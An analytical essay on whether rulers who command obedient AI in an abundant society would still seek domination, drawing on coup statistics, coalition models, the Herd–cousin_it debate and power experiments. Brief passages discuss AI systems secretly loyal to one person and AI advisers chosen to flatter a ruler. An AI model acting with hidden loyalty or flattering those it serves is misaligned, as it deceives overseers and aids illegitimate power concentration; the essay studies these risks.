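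A ruler might feel recognised in any of these cases. One who had ordered the shaping would know what the admiration was worth, but could have the machines do it and never mention it again. An heir might never find out about it. So a desire for sincere admiration can be worse for other people than a desire for obedience. A ruler who wants only obedience has no reason to interfere with what people think, but one who wants sincere admiration must either leave them free or change their minds.

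### Rulers who do without recognition

Hegel's argument shows that domination cannot give a ruler recognition from the people he dominates. A ruler who noticed this might change course, but people are bad at discounting flattery. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had students read an advertisement from a clothes shop that praised their sense of style. The students knew the shop was flattering everyone to sell clothes, but the praise still left them with a better impression of the shop on indirect measures. Rulers have stronger reasons to believe flattery, and nobody near them to correct it. Niyazov told an American television crew that he disliked seeing his portraits in the streets, but the people wanted them there.

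A ruler who noticed that his subjects' respect was false might not mind. The Caribbean planters gave up on honour but kept their slaves, since they still had the money and the power. Someone who mainly enjoys controlling people, or owning more than they do, still gets what he wants without their sincere respect.

Even a ruler who minded a great deal that deference was forced might go on forcing it. Xenophon imagined such a ruler in *Hiero*, a fourth-century BC dialogue between the tyrant of Syracuse and the poet Simonides. Hiero complains that people who give up their seats to him out of fear are not honouring him. Simonides asks why he does not give up being a tyrant. Hiero answers that he cannot, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or give back the lives he has taken. Simonides then advises him to spend his wealth on the city, so that people will obey him willingly and he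 will have the honour he wants while staying in power.

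## Rivalry inside a ruling group that already has everything

Ten people who jointly controlled a materially abundant society could all have plenty of its houses, medicine and machines, but only one could rank first. If two of them wanted that place, neither could buy the other off, because each would already have everything the other could offer. The ten would be a ruling coalition, the people whose joint support keeps a ruler in power and who can remove him. Members of such coalitions have often turned on their leaders.

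### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
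| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, including those the army did not carry out, such as the replacement of Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev by party colleagues in 1964. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or lost power through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it does not show that two thirds of all dictators fall to their colleagues. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a separate data set in which coups make up 246 of 374 irregular exits, almost the same proportion. It also cites research in which coups account for about a third of all exits from power in autocracies, more than any other kind.

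These figures show who removed the dictators but not why. In many poor countries, holding office was the surest way to get rich, so abundance would presumably have prevented some of the coups there. Other coups had motives that abundance would not remove, such as ambition or fear of the leader.

Insiders also decided the outcome of some cases that Svolik counts as uprisings. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds, but the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. A ruler with obedient machines would not depend on soldiers in this way, but people who shared command of the machines would still have to guard against each other.

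### Why allies cannot keep a bargain

According to Svolik, a dictator and his allies find it hard to share power because nobody stands above them to enforce the agreement, and any of them may resort to violence. The leader usually starts as the first among equals, then takes a little more than his share, for example by putting his own man in charge of the secret police. His allies can punish him only by removing him, and they might die if the attempt failed, so they may let it pass. Each time they do, he becomes harder to remove. If he is lucky several times, he ends up too strong for them to threaten, as Stalin did. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models this reasoning formally and calls dictators "contested" while their allies can still threaten them and "established" once they can't. Established dictators usually lose power in other ways, as when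 a stroke killed Stalin and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein.

Secrecy adds to the danger, because allies may mistake a harmless appointment for a grab for power, or overlook a real one. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that regular meetings under known rules, such as those of a politburo, make a ruling group more stable by letting its members see what the others are doing. But the rules help only if members can punish someone who breaks them. Svolik writes that collective leadership in China constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose coalitions were evenly balanced, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose followings were far larger than anyone else's.

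AI might serve as the enforcer that dictatorships have lacked. A ruling group could instruct its AI to refuse any order that broke the members' agreement, including an order to change that instruction. This would work only if all the members could check how the AI would behave. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, warns of AI systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. If members suspected their enforcer of this, they would be no safer than Stalin's colleagues were.

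### Which groups hold together

In 2008 Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published a model of which ruling groups can last when their members cannot make binding promises. In their model, a group lasts only if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to remove the rest and able to last after doing so.

Suppose a member's power is the number of machines he commands, and that removing people takes more than half of the group's total. A group of two members with 4 and 5 machines will not last, because the one with 5 can remove the other. A group of three with 4, 5 and 6 machines will last. No member has more than half of the 15 machines. Any two members together have enough to remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker can foresee this, so he refuses to join the plot.

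If a fourth member joins with 12 machines, the total is 27. He cannot remove the others alone, and nobody will help him, because he has more machines than any two of them together and could remove his helpers afterwards. The other three have 15 machines, which is more than half, and they know that they can last without him, so they remove him even though he is the strongest. If he had 16 machines, he would have more than half and could remove all three alone.

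Giving everyone ten times as many machines would change nothing in this example, because the outcome depends only on each member's share of the machines. But small secret changes can matter a great deal. If the member with 6 machines in the group of three built 4 more without the others knowing, he would have 10 of the 19 and could remove both of his partners.

In a later paper, Acemoglu and colleagues find that members of a junta may give up power in order to stay in the ruling group. In the example, the strongest man could save himself by cutting his 12 machines to 3. He and the members with 4 and 5 machines would then have 12 out of 18, and they could last as a group of three. The model assumes that members want as large a share of power as possible, so those with 4 and 5 would prefer him as a partner to the member with 6, whom they would remove. The later paper also finds that groups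 tend to shrink towards one-man rule if their members are short-sighted, because such members join a purge for the immediate gain without considering who will be next.

The result depends on members wanting a larger share of power. People who wanted only comfort would have no reason to purge anybody once there was plenty for all. The model shows how people who want rank or control would behave, but not how many members of a ruling group would want these things.

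### When nobody knows who ranks higher

In *Collision of Wills* (2003), the sociologist Roger Gould studied quarrels over small debts, insults and parking spaces that can end in killing. He argued that violence is more likely between friends and equals than between people whose difference in rank is already settled. An employee seldom fights his boss over who gives the orders, but two neighbours have to work out who will back down. According to City Journal, Gould found in data from American cities and Indian villages that people were four to eight times as likely to kill someone of equal status as someone of higher or lower status. He also cited research showing that both men and women who kill a sibling more often kill one of the same sex.

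Equals also spend more time together and more often want the same job or partner, which could explain part of that difference. Another prediction of Gould's hypothesis helps to separate the effect of rank from that of contact. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Roger V. Gould*, an account of his project, his research suggests that violence should rise in periods when the established social order is upset. Joint rulers who had just taken control of a society would be living in such a period, and might not have agreed on who among them ranked highest.

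In the model of ruling groups, three near-equals can form a stable group, whereas Gould expects near-equals to fight. The people in the model calculate the consequences of a purge several steps ahead, while those Gould describes lose their tempers because they refuse to be the one who gives way. A ruling group could be safe from plots and still split over an insult. Contests cause the greatest losses when the rivals are closely matched, as in the bidding for a place worth 4.

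### Standing and war

Governments, like the members of a ruling group, have no higher authority to settle their disputes. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow classified the motives for 94 wars since 1648 involving great or rising powers as security, material gain, standing, revenge or domestic politics. He found that standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of them, and security in only 19.

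These counts depend on how Lebow interpreted each war, and other historians could interpret the same documents differently. A review from Air University Press criticizes him for excluding conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths and for considering tests of statistical significance unnecessary because his list was complete. The larger problem is that the list contains only wars. To learn whether a desire for standing makes war more likely, researchers also have to study governments that wanted standing and stayed at peace.

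In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) compared times of war with times of peace. He inferred each country's standing from which governments sent it diplomats, giving more weight to diplomats from well-regarded countries. A country had a status deficit if its standing was lower than its leaders would expect given its power. Countries with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes, especially when the deficit was measured against their immediate peers. Both starting a conflict and winning one raised a country's standing over the next five and ten years.

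Renshon expanded this work into a book, *Fighting for Status* (2017), which several political scientists reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019). One of them, Robert Trager, pointed out that a country with a status deficit is by definition strong for its standing, so some of the results may reflect strength rather than dissatisfaction. Jack Levy noted that Germany, which Renshon uses as an example of a country driven by status, gave up its naval race with Britain in 1911 and 1912 rather than fight over it. Still, the finding that local rank matters most suggests that a ruling group would be prone to rivalry, because its members would be one another's closest peers.

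Lebow (2026) argues in his later book, *Why Nations Still Fight*, that war no longer benefits the governments that start it. In the wars and interventions since 1945, those governments tended to lose or to miss their political goals, and they did not gain status. Renshon's data reach back to the early nineteenth century and include much smaller disputes, so both findings may be right. Lebow attributes the persistence of war to miscalculation and arrogance. Someone plotting against his fellow rulers could make the same mistake.

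Lebow writes in *The Past and Future of War* that many leading powers wanted more even after others had recognised them as the strongest. His examples are Spain under Philip II and France under Louis XIV and Napoleon.

### What a challenger has to lose

Abundance makes first place relatively more attractive, but it also gives a challenger more to lose. Suppose that satisfaction from consuming c units is

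u(c) = 1 − 1/c

Suppose a person's satisfaction from wealth is 1 − 1/w, where w is their wealth and one unit is barely enough to survive on. Satisfaction is 0 at one unit and rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. A member of the ruling group with a fortune of one million units has a satisfaction of 0.999999, and doubling the fortune adds 0.0000005. If being first is worth 0.1 to him, he values it 200,000 times as much as another million units.

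But a failed bid could cost him everything he has, which is worth about 1. If p is his chance of success, bidding makes sense only if

p × 0.1 > (1 − p) × 1

so he needs a chance above 91 per cent. Now suppose the society is poor, and he has 2 units while the leader has 10. Taking the leader's place would raise his satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.9, plus the same 0.1 for being first, and failure would cost him 0.5. He would bid if his chance were above 50 per cent.

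Some people who write about AI expect material abundance to make coups rarer, because seizing power becomes less tempting as people get close to having everything they want. They point out that Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil. But Norway was already a rich democracy when it found the oil, with courts that could enforce agreements between politicians, so it is weak evidence of what would happen among people with no court above them.

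The calculation also assumes that failure costs everything, and the result changes a great deal if the loser keeps his comfort.

| What a failed bid costs the challenger | Value lost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 91% |
| A present rank worth 0.05, and all but 1,000 units | 0.051 | 34% |
| All but 1,000 units | 0.001 | 1% |

A loser who retires to a large house with 1,000 units is hardly less comfortable than before. If he also minds losing his present rank, he will be more cautious, but he will still take a one in three chance. A stronger desire for rank also lowers the chance of success he needs. Someone to whom first place is worth 1 will accept a 50 per cent chance even when failure means losing everything. The people who reach a ruling group probably care about rank more than most.

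Some rulers overthrown by their own rich families have gone on to live comfortably. In 1995 Hamad bin Khalifa of Qatar took power while his father, the emir, was abroad. His father lived in comfort in exile, and men loyal to him tried and failed to restore him the following year. Both sides were already very rich, so neither can have been fighting to escape poverty, though the emir's office brought control of the country's gas.

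### Striking first out of fear

A member of a ruling group who has no interest in leading it may still attack the others because he expects them to attack him. On 26 July 1794 Maximilien Robespierre told the French National Convention that there were conspirators among its members but refused to name them. Any deputy who thought he might be one of them now had a reason to act against him. The next day the Convention ordered Robespierre's arrest, and the day after that he went to the guillotine.

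Suppose two joint rulers are content with their shares and want nothing more. Whoever strikes first wins with a probability of s, and the loser loses everything. If one of them thinks the other will strike with a probability of q, he can expect to lose with a probability of 1 − s if he strikes now and q × s if he waits. Striking is safer when

q > (1 − s)/s

If s is 0.6, he should strike only if he thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to do so. If s is 0.95, the threshold falls to just over 5 per cent. Each knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion. The size of their fortunes does not affect the threshold, because each stands to lose the same fortune whether he strikes or waits.

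The faster a member of the ruling group can purge his partners, the more likely he is to win by striking first. A traditional plotter had to recruit officers, any of whom might betray him, and move troops through the streets. Someone who could give one order to every armed machine and lock his partners out in the same second would have a much better chance. Shared command could reduce the danger, for example if the machines obeyed only orders that most of the members had approved and carried them out after a delay.

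It is often hard to tell from plotters' own words whether they acted out of fear or ambition. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads the remark as mostly about status. Levy and a co-author think that Russia's leaders feared losing influence in the Balkans and a shift in the balance of power, and note that Sazonov wrote little about status in his report to the tsar the next day. A better test would be what a plotter would accept instead of power. A frightened plotter should be satisfied with a safe retirement, while one who wanted to be first would turn it down.

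A guarantee of this kind makes betrayal out of fear less likely but betrayal out of ambition more likely. Suppose each joint ruler's reluctance to betray an old friend amounts to 0.01. If the loser loses everything, this reluctance barely restrains them, and with s at 0.95 each will strike if his suspicion of the other is above 6 per cent. If the loser keeps 1,000 units, he has only 0.001 to lose, so neither will betray the other out of fear. But the same guarantee encourages an ambitious member to gamble on a one in a hundred chance of coming first. A ruling group would therefore want to protect losers if its members were mainly frightened and punish failed bids severely if they were mainly ambitious, but it would not be sure which they were.

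Past rulers also had a good reason to break promises of mercy, because a living rival could raise an army, as the Qatari emir's supporters tried to do. A rival with no access to the machines could do much less harm, so a winner could spare him more safely.

### What happens to everyone else

A rival who is losing inside the group may look for support outside it. In 508 BC the Athenian aristocrat Cleisthenes was losing to Isagoras, another aristocrat, and turned to the common people, promising them a larger part in government. Isagoras called in Spartan troops, but the people besieged him on the Acropolis until the Spartans left. Cleisthenes's reforms became the basis of Athenian democracy. The people were useful to him because there were enough of them to win a siege. Ordinary people would be little use as fighters against armed machines, so a rival would have less reason to promise them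 anything. He might still want their admiration, and two rivals competing for it could treat people generously, as rich families do when they compete to build the better hospital.

Evidence from modern governments suggests that rivalry within a ruling group is enough by itself to make outsiders less free. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, used facts such as each leader's health to estimate the risk of a revolution or a coup, then examined how political institutions changed. Leaders liberalised when the main threat came from the masses and became more autocratic when it came from insiders. If machines removed the threat of revolution, only the threat from insiders would remain, and it would push leaders towards autocracy.

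Fear of rivals can also make a government worse at serving people. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on why dictators give jobs that require competence to loyal followers, and why they restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. Capable machines would make loyal but incompetent ministers less harmful. But a ruler who feared a rival would still have a reason to control what people read, because rivals can use newspapers to find allies.

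Open fighting would be the worst outcome for people outside the group. Each rival would have a reason to destroy whatever supplied the other's machines, including power stations that might also supply whole cities. This risk is one argument for preferring a single secure ruler to several rivals.

People outside the group can also suffer when rivals make peace. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus agreed to rule Rome together and drew up a list of people to kill. Each gave up some of his own friends so that the others could be rid of their enemies. According to Plutarch, Octavian refused for two days to let Antony have Cicero killed, who had supported Octavian, but agreed on the third.

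## Whether secure power weakens the wish to dominate

Octavian, who let Antony have Cicero killed, became a much milder ruler after he defeated his rivals and took the name Augustus. About a century later, the philosopher Seneca used him as a lesson for the young emperor Nero. Although Augustus had pardoned a man who plotted to murder him, Seneca thought his late mildness was tired cruelty rather than mercy.

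A more hopeful explanation is that Augustus had nobody left to fear. If people dominate others mainly because they feel threatened, a post-scarcity ruler should be even milder, being far safer than Augustus was. Safety would make much less difference if people dominate others because they enjoy it.

### The case for secure rulers

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, takes the hopeful view. He asks what would happen if artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, obeyed one person. He wrote the post for LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, alongside a debate with another member, cousin_it. The two exchanged drafts for about a month, each strengthening his essay against the other's, and still disagreed at the end.

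Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm. When powerful people have treated others badly, he argues, it was usually for reasons that security and good advice would remove. Some were greedy, like Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Some feared losing power, because a deposed king might be tortured to death along with his family. Others were badly informed. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that production was crippled for years, and eventually killed himself. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to exploit others for resources or fear their armies, and could get accurate information from an honest AI.

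Herd adds that people's characters change with their circumstances. He expects a secure ruler to improve over decades or centuries of reflection, criticism and conversation with the AI. He puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 per cent and the risk of very bad ones at 1 to 10 per cent. He admits that these guesses are unreliable and that he has spent limited time on the question.

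Together, those two ranges leave almost no room for outcomes in between, such as a comfortable society in which one person decides what everyone may publish. This is partly because Herd defines a good outcome as one that the people living in it would mostly approve of, as would many thoughtful people today. He counts a future locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy. His estimate is therefore mainly about whether people would live well, and a society of contented subordinates could count as good.

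Herd briefly considers rulers who want adoration. Such a ruler might interfere with particular people or projects, but Herd thinks this could seem a minor drawback of an otherwise wonderful society. He doubts that many rulers would control minds to win admiration, since most people would think it evil and forced admiration is much less appealing. He jokes that everyone might have to celebrate a festival named after the ruler for a decade or a millennium, but expects that "most humans would rather spend eternity as a great hero than a great villain".

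But wanting to be a hero is also a desire about one's place among other people. A hero needs admirers and may resent it when they prefer somebody else. Herd concedes in a footnote that the desire for power or dominance is somewhat separate from kindness. So by his own account, a ruler could be kind on balance and still want everyone else to stay beneath him.

### The case against

cousin_it argues that the more absolute and unaccountable a ruler's power has been, the worse his subjects have usually fared. He also uses Leopold, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so that his character cannot explain the difference. cousin_it puts it down to the size of the gap in power. But Leopold also expected to make a fortune from Congolese rubber, while in Belgium he had a parliament to deal with and no such fortune to make. The comparison is good evidence that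 accountability protects people from a ruler who wants something from them, but it does not show how he would have treated the Congolese if he had wanted nothing.

People whom the powerful did not need have fared badly too. cousin_it points out that the early United States had little use for the labour of Native Americans. Herd replies that the settlers wanted their land, so greed explains this case as well. cousin_it then imagines a ruler rich enough to spare land and everything else for his favourite creatures. These need not be the people who already exist, since the ruler could create new creatures or keep only the people he liked. Even a well-meaning ruler might force a religion on everyone or try to "convert" gay people. cousin_it does not expect an honest AI to prevent this, because rulers have always wanted advisers who agree with them and would choose an AI that does the same.

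Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask the AI for flattery and would remember having asked. Mao Zedong's behaviour in 1959 gives reason to doubt this answer. Herd cites Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which ate insects as well as grain, as an example of incompetence without malice. But Mao also heard some of the truth that summer, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the programme that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. The famine grew worse and killed tens of millions in all. An AI adviser could not be frightened into silence as Peng's colleagues were, but a ruler could still ignore it or replace it.

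A reader of Herd's post raised a different objection, that most wicked people are not sadists but are willing to do great harm for a small profit or pleasure. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, since the ruler's AI could produce as much as anyone wanted. This is a good answer for goods such as rubber, but a ruler could still gain a little rank or control by harming people. Herd himself says that Russian nobles could have eased their serfs' lives by giving up fairly little comfort, and that they gave the serfs' well-being little weight. A ruler who gave his subjects' well-being equally little weight would cure their diseases if he lost nothing by it, but might not let them do anything that made him feel less important.

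### Who ends up in power

Herd believes that powerful people are only modestly worse than average in temperament. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects a larger difference, because someone who would seize a whole society is probably self-obsessed and likely to have dark triad traits. Such a person might also harm people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson compares human takeover with AI takeover in what he calls a rough research note, and he leans towards thinking the human one worse.

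He also sees a reason for hope, similar to Herd's, in that much of the harm such people do is a means to something else. Someone who already led the world and had everything would have less reason to do it. The two points are compatible, since abundance could make a selfish or manipulative ruler much easier to live under but do little about a vengeful one.

The effect of selection depends on how strongly the struggle for power favours cruel people. Suppose that one person in a hundred enjoys making most other people suffer. The risk of such a ruler is 1 per cent if these people are as likely as anyone else to take control, 10 per cent if they are eleven times as likely, and about a third if they are fifty times as likely. Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent therefore holds only if the advantage is at most elevenfold or such people are rarer than one in a hundred.

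In ordinary organisations, people with psychopathic tendencies seem only slightly more likely than others to become leaders, according to an analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019). But company leaders answer to boards and can lose employees, while nobody could check a person who controlled the machines.

Who seeks a position also depends on what it offers. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) paid students in India according to the dice rolls they reported, and those whose reports suggested cheating were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where officials take few bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that the more honest students preferred public service. These studies measured dishonesty, not cruelty. Still, if people choose positions partly for what they can get away with, one that let them get away with anything would attract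 some of the worst candidates.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people, whether unconditional love or "having everyone cowering in fear", so a ruler would want to keep people around. Another replied that dictators commonly choose fear, and that a ruler might find AI companions just as satisfying and replace humans with them. The first reader's argument is a reason to expect humanity to survive under such a ruler, but the same need for other people could lead the ruler to dominate them.

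### Experiments on power and insecurity

Herd says that psychology supports his view, though only indirectly. Some of the best support comes from Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010), who ran five experiments on group leaders. Most leaders did what was good for the group. But those who most wanted dominance protected their position at the group's expense when it was unstable, for example by withholding useful information or excluding a skilled member. Leaders in stable positions did not. These leaders were trying to keep power, however, so the experiments do not show whether a secure leader would enjoy humiliating people.

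*The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) reports another experiment, which varied power and respect separately. In it, 213 students were told that each would work with an unseen partner for a firm called Grow Inc. Some became the "Idea Producer", a role that other students supposedly admired. The rest became the "Worker", who checked for typos and whom other students supposedly looked down on. Every student then chose from a list of ten tasks what the partner had to do to enter a draw for $50. An earlier group of students had rated five of the tasks as demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times, and five as fairly harmless, such as telling a joke. About half the students could choose without any risk, while the others had partners who could remove them from the draw for choosing tasks the partners disliked.

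Students with full power and a despised role chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for those with full power and an admired role (p = .03). Students in either role whose partners could retaliate did not differ significantly from those with full power and an admired role.

This partly supports Herd, because safety from retaliation did not make students crueller when they also had others' respect. But the students who demeaned their partners most were just as safe and lacked that respect. A ruler who relied on force might never gain it.

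The difference between the two groups is less than half a task, and each had only about 57 students. An experiment of that size would miss a real effect as big as this one about two times in five, so those that do find one tend to overestimate it. In a 2015 study that repeated 100 psychology experiments, the effects were on average about half their original size. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky later joined Eric Anicich in research on workplaces. According to a 2016 account by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people with power but little status are at risk of treating others rudely because of their position, not because they are unpleasant. This is useful further evidence, but it comes from the same team, so it is not an independent replication.

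Feeling incompetent may have a similar effect. Fast and Chen's *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009) reports four studies in which powerful people were more aggressive if they doubted their competence. In one, about a hundred people wrote about a time when they had or lacked power and felt competent or incompetent. They then chose how loud a horn should sound when a student answered a question wrongly, and those who had written about being powerful and incompetent chose the loudest. Another study surveyed people about their power at work, their competence and their aggression. In two of the four studies, the aggression disappeared when researchers boosted people's sense of their own worth. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple ‘Thanks’ Can Tame the Barking Boss*, which describes this work, suggests that making a boss feel appreciated can help.

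A ruler whose AI was better than him at everything might often feel incompetent. Praise from the AI could make him less aggressive, and in the laboratory even false praise had this effect. So honest criticism might sometimes make him more dangerous, though Herd expects him to learn from hearing himself called a tyrant, a child and a buffoon. Brad Bushman and Roy Baumeister (1998) found in two studies of 540 students that narcissists were especially aggressive towards someone who had given them an insulting evaluation. Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014) found that managers who doubted their own ability were less likely to ask their staff for suggestions.

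Other research finds that power can produce contempt even when it is not threatened. David Kipnis (1972) had about thirty students manage workers in a simulated company. Half had the power to raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The workers were fictional, and their output was the same for every manager. The managers with these powers tried to influence the workers more often than the other managers did, thought less of their work and were less interested in meeting them. They also tended to credit their own control for the workers' efforts.

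Kipnis's sample was tiny, but Jennifer Georgesen and Monica Harris (1998) combined a larger body of studies and found that people with more power rate others' performance lower and their own higher. Kipnis's managers had little reason to feel threatened, so safety alone would probably not have ended their contempt. A ruler who controlled everyone's allowance could easily come to believe, as those managers did, that people did worthwhile things only because of him.

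Whether power-holders improve with time is harder to study. In experiments by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), leaders divided money between themselves and their followers and could take more by shrinking the total. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effects of power over time. But abundance would remove the temptation of money, and these experiments are weak evidence of how centuries of power would change people.

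### Cruelty without profit

Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom in its last period, which he says he knows about only from asking two AI models. In his account, nobles exploited serfs out of a simple desire for wealth, were seldom sadistic, and committed some of the worst abuses when they faced ruin. He also says they put less effort into justifying serfdom than American slaveholders put into justifying slavery.

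Historians support much of this. Peter Kolchin compared Russian serfdom and American slavery in *Unfree Labor* (1987), and he too found that Russian nobles defended their system less vigorously. Many lived far from their estates and interfered less in their serfs' daily lives than American masters did in their slaves' lives. Russian nobles were also deeply in debt, and by 1859 they had mortgaged about two thirds of their serfs.

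But greed explains less than Herd suggests. According to Jerome Blum's *Lord and Peasant in Russia* (1961), rich nobles kept huge household staffs, sometimes hundreds of serfs, many more than the work required. These serfs grew no grain, and keeping them for display helped use up the nobles' money. Masters who took more interest in people were not always easier to live under, either. American slaveholders who prided themselves on caring for their slaves often interfered in the slaves' marriages and worship. Herd also accepts that Russian nobles probably often exploited serfs sexually, but attributes this largely to sexual desire rather than a wish to dominate. Women who could not refuse suffered whatever the motive, and abundance would not remove sexual desire.

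Herd is probably right that outright sadism was rare, but it was hard to stop. In 1768 a Russian court found the noblewoman Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 people, mostly women and girls who worked in her house. Killing them destroyed her own property, so she cannot have done it for profit. Her serfs had complained many times before two of them got a petition to Catherine the Great. More ordinary violence was common. Steven Hoch found that managers of a large estate at Petrovskoe had most of the adult men flogged at least once within two years in the 1820s. They were mainly punishing theft and poor work, which fits Herd's view that cruelty usually had a practical purpose.

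Serfdom is a poor test of how a post-scarcity ruler would behave, because the nobles lived off the serfs' labour. Rulers who mistreated people whose labour they did not need are a better test. Empress Anna of Russia made Prince Mikhail Golitsyn one of her jesters, apparently to punish him for marrying a Catholic. In 1740 she married him to one of her servants and had guards keep the couple overnight in a palace built of ice. Both survived. Anna gained nothing material from this, and Golitsyn was no danger to her. But his relatives had led an attempt to limit her powers when she came to the throne ten years earlier, so she may have been taking revenge for an old threat.

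By 1937 Stalin had defeated every rival inside the party and was what Svolik calls an established dictator. In 1937 and 1938, his police shot about 680,000 people. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and feared enemies at home who might help the invaders. If so, removing his rivals had not made him feel safe. After the war, Stalin made Khrushchev do a squatting Ukrainian dance in front of other leaders, which Khrushchev later said was hard for him. Stalin may have wanted to test Khrushchev's obedience, or may just have found the dance funny.

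Louis XIV had ruled in person for more than twenty years and was at the height of his power when he outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685. He had already quartered soldiers in Protestant homes to force people to convert. Perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, many of them skilled workers, so the policy made France poorer. His persecution of Protestants is a clear example of what cousin_it fears, a powerful ruler imposing his beliefs. But officials had exaggerated how many Protestants had already converted, and Louis may have thought few were left. Herd could reasonably argue that an honest adviser would have corrected him, though the correction would not have changed his wish for a country with one religion.

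These cases were not picked at random, and historians are more likely to record an ice palace than a decade in which a ruler left people alone. They show that rulers sometimes harm people for reasons other than profit, but not how often. A fairer test would take every ruler who became much safer, for example by defeating the last rival, and compare how the ruler treated harmless people before and after. Even that would not settle the question, because every past ruler aged and could be poisoned, so none was as safe as the one Herd describes.

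Rulers' fear has also protected the people they rule. Leaders have tended to liberalise when the main threat to them came from the masses, and players in experimental games destroyed more of each other's money when their victims could not tell who was to blame. A perfectly safe ruler would have less reason to be cruel out of fear, but would also not be restrained by fear of retaliation.

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) found that some people will work for the chance to hurt somebody who has done nothing to them. Students could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, but in one version they had to complete a dull task first. Only those who scored high on sadism were willing to do so. The study was small, and noise in a laboratory is far milder than torture. But such people were not defending themselves, so being safe would not remove their motive. Herd agrees about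 the worst of them, and lists among the risks a ruler whom no amount of safety, joy or information would improve.

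## Whether a ruler can keep the top rank while everyone else becomes rich

A ruler who was neither cruel nor frightened might still want to hold the top rank. Whether everyone else could become rich under such a ruler depends on how the ruler compares their own fortune with other people's.

Suppose the ruler holds 10^15 units (a million billion) and each of ten billion other people holds 1. For simplicity, suppose also that people consume in proportion to what they hold. Raising everyone else to 10,000 units would take about 10^14, a tenth of what the ruler has. The ruler would keep 9 × 10^14, still 90 billion times as much as anyone else.

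| What the ruler compares | Loss because others gain | Loss from paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | None | Whatever a tenth of the ruler's own consumption was worth |
| Difference (d = 1) | 9,999 units of the gap | 10^14 units of the gap |
| Ratio | 9.21b | 0.105(1 + b) |

Under the rank form, the ruler stays ahead of everyone, and a ruler with nothing left to buy would hardly miss the tenth. Under the difference form, other people's gains narrow the gap by only about a ten-billionth as much as the ruler's own expense does, so this ruler would barely notice those gains if somebody else had paid.

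Under the ratio form, the ruler goes from having 10^15 times the average to 90 billion times the average. Other people's gains lower the ruler's satisfaction by b times ln 10,000, or 9.21b. The expense lowers it by ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, through the ruler's own consumption and by another 0.105b through the comparison with others. If b is 0.5, the two losses are 4.6 and 0.16, so other people's gains lower the ruler's satisfaction about 29 times as much as the expense does.

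### Goodwill against comparison

The ruler may also care about other people. Let g be the weight the ruler puts on their satisfaction, and suppose that satisfaction is ln m when each of them consumes m. The ruler's own satisfaction under the ratio form is then

(1 + b)·ln c − b·ln m + g·ln m

The ruler gives everyone 10,000 units if

9.21(g − b) > 0.105(1 + b)

The table gives the goodwill needed for rulers of different wealth.

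| Ruler's holdings | Share given away | g needed if b = 0 | g needed if b = 0.1 | g needed if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.613 |
| 10^15 | 10% | 0.011 | 0.113 | 0.517 |
| 10^18 | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.10001 | 0.50002 |

A ruler who never compares fortunes needs very little goodwill to share his wealth, and less as he gets richer. This is the hopeful argument that abundance makes generosity cheap. But a ruler who does compare will share only if his goodwill exceeds his dislike of other people's gains, however rich he becomes, because abundance removes only the expense of giving.

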